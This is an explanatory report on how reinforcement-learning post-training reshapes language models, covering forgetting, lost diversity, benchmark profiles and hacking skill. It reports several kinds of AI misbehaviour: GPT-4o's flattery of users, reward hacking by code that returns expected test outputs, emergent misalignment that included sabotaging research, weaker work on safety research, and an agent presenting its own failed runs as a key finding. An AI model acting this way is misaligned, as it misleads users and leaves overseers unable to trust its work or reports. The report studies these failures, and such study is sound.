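| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RL probably caused most of the loss in reading comprehension, because the SFT model scored fairly close to GPT-3 on both tests. In translation, SFT accounted for 5 of the 13 points lost. On HellaSwag, the RL model did slightly better than the SFT model. These shares are approximate because RL started from a slightly different SFT model than the one in the table.

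The team addressed this with a mixed objective. During RL, they also trained the model to predict pretraining text, using eight pretraining examples for every rollout. This restored the SQuADv2 score and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, but translation remained three points below it. Contractors liked the model's answers as much as before, but training took twice as long.

A stronger KL penalty worked less well. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't remove the losses, and it greatly reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty applied only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, few of which resembled the public tests. The pretraining text covered a much wider range of language.

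Later evidence suggests that such losses are common but usually limited. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. They compared answers question by question because gains can hide losses in an average score. After correcting for lucky guesses, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, where "moderate" means losses on 10% to 20% of questions. The losses were largest in culture and general knowledge.

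Harmon and colleagues don't separate RL from SFT in their results for reasoning models, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from rewards. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, one of the worst cases, failed mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

### Less varied answers

An ordinary reward scores each answer separately, so it can't favour a varied set of answers. Sixteen copies of the highest-scoring summary get a higher average reward than sixteen good summaries that differ. Training can therefore reduce variety even when nobody intends it.

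Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this loss of diversity in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained it to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO and a preference reward model. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RL model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. The two models did not differ meaningfully on a measure of whether the summaries contradicted or implied one another.

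Summaries of *different* posts also became slightly more alike. To see whether the reward model was responsible, the team drew 16 summaries from the SFT model for each post and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing summaries this way didn't make different posts' summaries more alike in wording or meaning. Both methods used the same reward model, so RL training itself must have contributed to the loss of diversity.

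Raising the KL penalty reduced both the quality and the variety of the summaries, even though it should have kept the model closer to the more varied SFT model. Yue's team found something similar in mathematics, where a KL penalty lowered coverage.

The result may not apply to every task. In initial tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, though they suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers. The RL model also wrote better summaries than the SFT model, even of news articles, which were not in the training data.

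Comparing an RL model with its SFT starting point also misses any variety that SFT removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

Verifiable rewards can also narrow a model's answers. For example, Qwen used fewer strategies per question after RL on mathematics. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) links this kind of loss to training for too long. That fits Yue's longest run, in which coverage fell mostly late in training, so stopping earlier might have preserved some variety without giving up much. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) proposes another remedy, which is to include variety in the reward.

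### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

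A second reward can have this effect without any change to the first. Suppose a user announces a plan to quit their job that afternoon. A frank reply gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.2 from the thumbs reward, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is the main reward plus $w$ times the thumbs reward, the frank reply scores higher only when

$$1.0+0.2w>0.6+0.9w,$$

which means $w<0.57$. With any larger weight, RL makes flattery more likely, although the main reward still gives the frank reply a higher score.

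OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. None of the evaluations it used to decide on a release tracked flattery. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that may have caused the problem. The users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to test for flattery and to block releases over such problems.

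The evidence against the thumbs data is suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the same update with and without the thumbs reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, who had co-led the InstructGPT team, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong, in a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

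### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

A reward can also discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know something. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 20% sure of an answer expects 0.2 points from guessing and 0 from writing "I don't know", so guessing is always better.

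Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The expected score is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At 20% confidence, a threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 and the expected score $0.2-0.8=-0.6$. A threshold of 0.9 makes the penalty 9 and the expected score $0.2-7.2=-7$. Saying "I don't know" still scores 0, so it is now the better choice in both cases.

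To see the effect on training, suppose a group of eight rollouts contains four "I don't know" answers, one correct guess and three wrong guesses. The table shows GRPO's advantages with and without a penalty of 1 for each error.

| Answer | Number of rollouts | Advantage, no penalty | Advantage, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 1 | +2.65 | +1.89 |
| Wrong guess | 3 | −0.38 | −1.13 |
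| "I don't know" | 4 | −0.38 | +0.38 |

The penalty for wrong answers causes the training step to make "I don't know" more likely. Without it, the step would make that reply less likely, as it does for a wrong answer. The penalty works only if the model sometimes answers "I don't know", because a group of eight wrong guesses gives no signal, however large the penalty is.

Kalai and colleagues' argument is about benchmarks as much as training. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who wants high scores therefore has a reason to build a model that guesses. The argument explains the incentives convincingly, but it doesn't measure how much guessing any particular reward has caused.

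There is some evidence that RL makes a model's confidence less reliable. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives a 60% probability are correct 60% of the time. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated before RL but not afterwards.

A right-or-wrong reward would be expected to have this effect. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time, and the model can't tell the cases apart. Pretraining favours giving A a probability of 0.6. In RL, a model that chooses A with probability $q$ earns an average of

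$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

which is highest when $q=1$. The model becomes more accurate by always choosing A, but its probabilities no longer show how uncertain the answer is. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human preferences, though, so its case doesn't show how much a right-or-wrong reward would contribute.

Developers could instead ask the model to state its confidence and reward it for doing so honestly. One such reward is $c-(q-c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is now the stated confidence. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$. A model that is right 20% of the time and states 20% confidence receives an average reward of 0.04. If it stated 90% confidence instead, the average would be −0.45. Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of this form and reported much better calibration with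 no loss of accuracy.

Preference rewards can encourage either confidence or caution. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that they favour confidence because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. But OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to reward humility about the model's knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly why the model sometimes hedged too much, even when a question had a fairly clear answer.

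Caution can make a model less useful. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common myths, the largest model trained with RL alone answered 75.5% of questions truthfully and 75.2% both truthfully and informatively. When the prompt instructed it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, the share of truthful replies rose to 87.9%, but the share that were both truthful and informative fell to 38.2%. A penalty for errors could have a similar effect if developers set it too high.

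Released models still differ greatly in how often they guess. *All evaluations*, a set of results from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer when it didn't give a correct one. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, and in November 2026 the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

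The companies don't publish enough detail about their rewards to show whether this difference comes from RL. Knowledge alone doesn't explain it, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%. The rate also depends on a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort, but the firm had reported 11% for the same model at high effort in October.

### Compassion after training on other things

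Some developers try to give a model values before post-training, but later rewards may weaken those values. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, studied this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They tested it on 30 English questions. In one, a farmer asks how to deal with several hundred wild horses that are ruining the pasture. A good answer gives practical help but also considers the animals' welfare.

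The model scored 60.2% before post-training. The team then ran GRPO on two copies, using 1,500 prompts for each. The copy trained on general requests for help scored 15.4%, and the copy trained on programming requests scored 30.3%. If the two kinds of training had the same effect, a gap this large would occur about 1% of the time.

Neither reward measured compassion, so both drift and trading could have contributed. Seawell and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for pleasing users makes it less likely to raise ethical points that nobody asked for. They cite Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the strongest predictors of which answer people prefer. That finding would also help explain the flattering version of GPT-4o.

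However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, because each copy also had a different reward model. Swapping the reward models would have helped separate the two effects. The study also had no third domain, so it can't show whether requests for help are unusually harmful or programming is unusually harmless.

The scores after SFT make the result harder to interpret. RL on programming halved the compassion score, while SFT on programming left it about the same, at 65.2%. SFT on general requests lowered it to 35.7%. On a broader test of moral reasoning in three languages, the RL models scored 28.0% and 25.9%, and the SFT models scored 52.3% and 51.2%. The RL runs may therefore have made the models' answers worse in general. If so, the low compassion scores are weak evidence about values in particular.

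### When learned cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the developer intended. For example, a model can pass a fixed set of programming tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. RL rewards this code as it would a real solution, so the model becomes more likely to write code like it. The program doesn't work on other inputs, and learning to cheat can also affect how the model behaves in unrelated tasks.

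In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it with RL on programming tasks from the company's own training environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to the programming rewards and tried to sabotage research.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared, so rewarded cheating alone doesn't explain the misconduct. A plausible explanation is that pretraining text associates cheating with other bad behaviour, and permission to cheat breaks that association. Because the researchers supplied the ways to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training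 would lead to the same result.

In a separate paper on inoculation prompting, Anthropic notes that choosing an effective prompt in advance can be difficult and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. The paper also cites Azarbal and colleagues (2025), who found that using such prompts during RL reduced reward hacking itself. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of broad misconduct from ordinary tests until something in the context triggers it.

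Developers can't always trace bad behavior to a particular reward. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse on work framed as safety research and that the gap grew during RL, but did not find the exact cause.

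## What the benchmark profiles of released models show

Outsiders can look for specialisation by comparing many released models on many benchmarks, since they can rarely compare a commercial model with a version trained on different feedback. If one model beats another at programming but loses to it at mathematics, the two have different profiles, possibly because their developers rewarded different things.

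### A general component and a weaker one

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combined 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The first component captured about half of the variance. The benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA-Diamond. A model with a high value on this component is good at nearly everything, so Epoch calls the component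 general capability.

The second component has both positive and negative weights. The table shows the largest.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Do office and programming work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | +0.33 |
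| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predict where a ball in a picture will roll | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |

Of two models with the same general capability, the one better at agent tasks scores higher on this component, and the one better at vision and mathematics scores lower. The five highest scores belonged to Anthropic's Claude models, which is why Epoch nicknamed the component "Claudiness". The five lowest belonged to OpenAI models, including both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component doesn't just separate strong models from weak ones.

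When Epoch compared the size of each component with those in random data of the same shape, the second was only borderline significant and the later ones were consistent with noise. Most of the variance outside the first component therefore isn't clear evidence of specialisation. Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores, each from the five models with the most similar known scores. If those models were often from the same company, the estimates could make that company's models look more alike than they are.

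### Why benchmarks agree so much

Rank correlations also suggest that general ability dominates. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Epoch AI found a median of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (One paragraph of the analysis swaps these numbers, but its conclusion only makes sense this way round.) A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming almost as well as its rank on another programming test does.

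Much of this agreement may come from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch gives the example of a benchmark that covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

Pooling models from several generations can hide strong specialisation within each generation. Suppose three companies each release one model per generation, and every new model beats every older one on both of two benchmarks. Within each generation, the companies specialise so strongly that the two benchmarks rank their models in opposite orders, giving a correlation of −1. Across two generations, the correlation is +0.54, and across four it is +0.89. A median of 0.68 is therefore compatible with large differences between the models available in any one month.

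### Claude and GPT models by field

Epoch also calculates its index from the benchmarks of a single field, so a model's level in that field can be compared with its general level. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026), most generations of Claude scored above their general level in software engineering. Claude models scored below it in mathematics, but the gap may be closing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level in mathematics, while earlier models had larger gaps. These indices measure models against each other, so "underperforms" means that Claude did worse at mathematics than its general level would suggest, not that it was bad at the subject.

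OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the opposite profile. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a general score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score (164) but a higher software engineering score (167).

The index itself changes between publications by about as much as the gaps that make up these profiles. In the October issue of the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the same two models general scores of 169 and 166, each two or three points different from the model's score in the other publication. Astra's lead over Fable changed by only one point, though, so comparing models within one publication is safer than comparing scores from different ones.

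*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The software engineering weakness that OpenAI's models show in Epoch's index is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the benchmarks in that index.

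### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch's 2025 analysis proposes two explanations for the large general component. The "deep" explanation is as follows:

1. A single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated.
2. All a developer can do is raise this ability.
3. A better model is therefore better at everything, so one component captures most of the differences between models.

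The "contingent" explanation leads to the same scores from different premises:

1. Models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes its own work.
2. Customers want a model that can do many things.
3. Developers have enough money to work on all these abilities at once.
4. A newer model is therefore better at everything, because its developer paid for each improvement.

If the deep explanation is right, it matters little which tasks a developer rewards, as long as the rewards raise the underlying ability. But if the contingent explanation is right, each skill improves only when someone trains it, and general progress lasts only as long as developers can pay for the training.

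AI history includes both specialised and general systems. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch sees the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models were not also exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on RL environments for particular industries is stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy so many if training on one task improved all the others. But they might still buy them if RL transferred well, for instance because direct practice gets results sooner. Claude's gap in mathematics has narrowed, which fits either explanation, because Anthropic may have trained its models more on mathematics or a general improvement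 may have raised their scores.

The controlled experiments on small models count against both extreme views, that a model's abilities are completely separate and that they all depend on a single shared ability. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, training on any domain improved mathematics, which wouldn't happen if abilities were completely separate, unless the whole gain came from better-formed answers. But only training on logic improved logic much, which a single shared ability can't explain.

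To separate the explanations for commercial models, someone would have to change the training of one skill and leave the rest alone. Suppose a company's scores in programming and mathematics both rise by ten points a year. If it stopped all work on mathematics and continued with programming, the deep explanation predicts that the mathematics score would still rise by about ten points, while the contingent one predicts that it would stay the same. As long as the company works on both, the two explanations predict the same scores.

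Outsiders can't run that experiment, so Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they weren't trained on, and checking whether the results follow general capability. But nobody outside a company knows what its models were trained on. Selection is also a problem, because people pay more attention to a new benchmark when the best models do badly on it.

### Tests on unfamiliar work

Some tests from 2026 come close to this proposal. In one, Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing charts, building interactive data tools and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task.

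*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

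This difference fits the argument that RL works best where results are easy to check, but clear instructions also make a task easier for a model that was never trained on it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, scored about the same on Epoch's general index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work and Fable averaged 82%, and that neither met the standard for employees. If the tasks were comparable to those in October, when the companies' previous models tied, Anthropic's new model had improved by 17 points and OpenAI's had not improved.

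If a single ability determined performance on all tasks, two models that tie on a broad index shouldn't differ this much. But an average over only 11 tasks is imprecise. If Fable's lead varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average lead would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point lead would then probably be real, though its size would be quite uncertain. The index also relies on benchmarks, which Hong and colleagues note are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. The two models may be equally good at such tasks but differ in judgement, and the score doesn't show whether feedback caused that difference.

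Epoch's researchers also had models play Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old card-based strategy game, and its 2026 sequel. The models had much less knowledge of the sequel, but GPT-6 Astra still won 35% of its games at the hardest setting. On the original's hardest setting, which is harder than the sequel's, Astra won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while the other models won almost none.

The result for the sequel suggests that the best models can apply what they know to a new game. But it is weak evidence for a deep ability, because the sequel resembles the original and OpenAI may have trained its models on other strategy games. The wide gap between OpenAI's models and the rest may also exaggerate the difference in skill. Winning requires many good decisions in a row, so a model that plays slightly worse can lose nearly every game.

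### Uneven success within one company

OpenAI has data on its own models' work that outsiders lack. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks down OpenAI's estimates by how long a task would take a person. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours.

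Monitoring and this kind of programming may differ greatly in difficulty, so these results don't show that OpenAI rewarded monitoring more. An agent that monitors a training run may only have to notice that something has gone wrong and report it, whereas code that serves a model has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may give it easier tasks of one kind than of the other.

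We could learn more about specialisation from these estimates if another company's agents had attempted the same tasks, though the results would still show only that the agents had different strengths. Success rose by 22 or 23 points on both shorter and longer tasks, which could come from better general ability or from training on many kinds of research work.

### Other causes of the same profile

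Developers don't publish their feedback data, so outsiders can't tell from benchmark scores alone how much of a model's unusual strength comes from RL. Claude's strength in software engineering could come from RL on programming tasks or from more or better code in pretraining. Developers can also combine the two, as Cursor did for Composer 2.

Product design also affects benchmark profiles. A company that mainly sells a programming agent has good reason to improve how its model uses files and software tools, which can raise scores on agent benchmarks without improving the model's reasoning. Scores also depend on how much a model reasons before answering. Epoch reduces this problem by using each model's best result across reasoning settings, but companies still choose which settings to offer. Models differ widely in how readily they guess, and guessing raises scores on any benchmark that doesn't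 penalise errors.

These causes are hard to separate because companies change many things between releases. Comparing two versions of one model is more informative, especially if the developer removed a known kind of training material from one of them.

### Hacking skill in Kimi and Mythos

The Chinese company Moonshot made a comparison of this kind for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

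Moonshot says on its Kimi blog that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, including RL on hundreds of domains at once. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, likewise concludes that the two models share a base and differ mainly in post-training. The large rise in hacking skill therefore probably came from post-training, as did the material that Moonshot removed. Without that material, the score still rose by 48 points, which is 83% of the 57.5 points it would have risen with it.

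What this implies depends on whether Moonshot removed RL tasks. Constantin refers to "hacking data", which could mean example answers for SFT, RL tasks or both. If Moonshot removed only examples, RL may still have rewarded the model for successful attacks, and the 81% shows little about transfer. If Moonshot also removed every RL task that involved an attack, most of the new hacking skill must have come from other training, such as general programming. That would be strong evidence that feedback on one kind of work can greatly improve a model's performance on another.

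Even then, some of the remaining tasks could have been similar to hacking. A model that learns to find and repair security flaws also learns much of what it needs to exploit them. Scores on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, so a 48-point rise in hacking looks too large to be a side effect of better programming.

But the two tests don't share a scale, and an attack usually takes several steps that all have to work. If an attack took ten independent steps, raising each step's success rate from 89.5% to 97.9% would raise the overall rate from 33% to 81%. A modest improvement in general programming could therefore produce a large jump on the hacking test.

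The same uncertainty applies to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that it scored 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from the same month. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the general index and 171 on the cybersecurity index. We would expect this if hacking skill followed general ability, but also if both companies trained for it about equally. Some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

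Anthropic could have produced Mythos's score by rewarding successful attacks, or the skill could have developed through RL on ordinary programming. Anthropic could test which explanation is right by training a second copy of Mythos from the same base without any attack tasks in its RL, then comparing the two on the same hacking tests.
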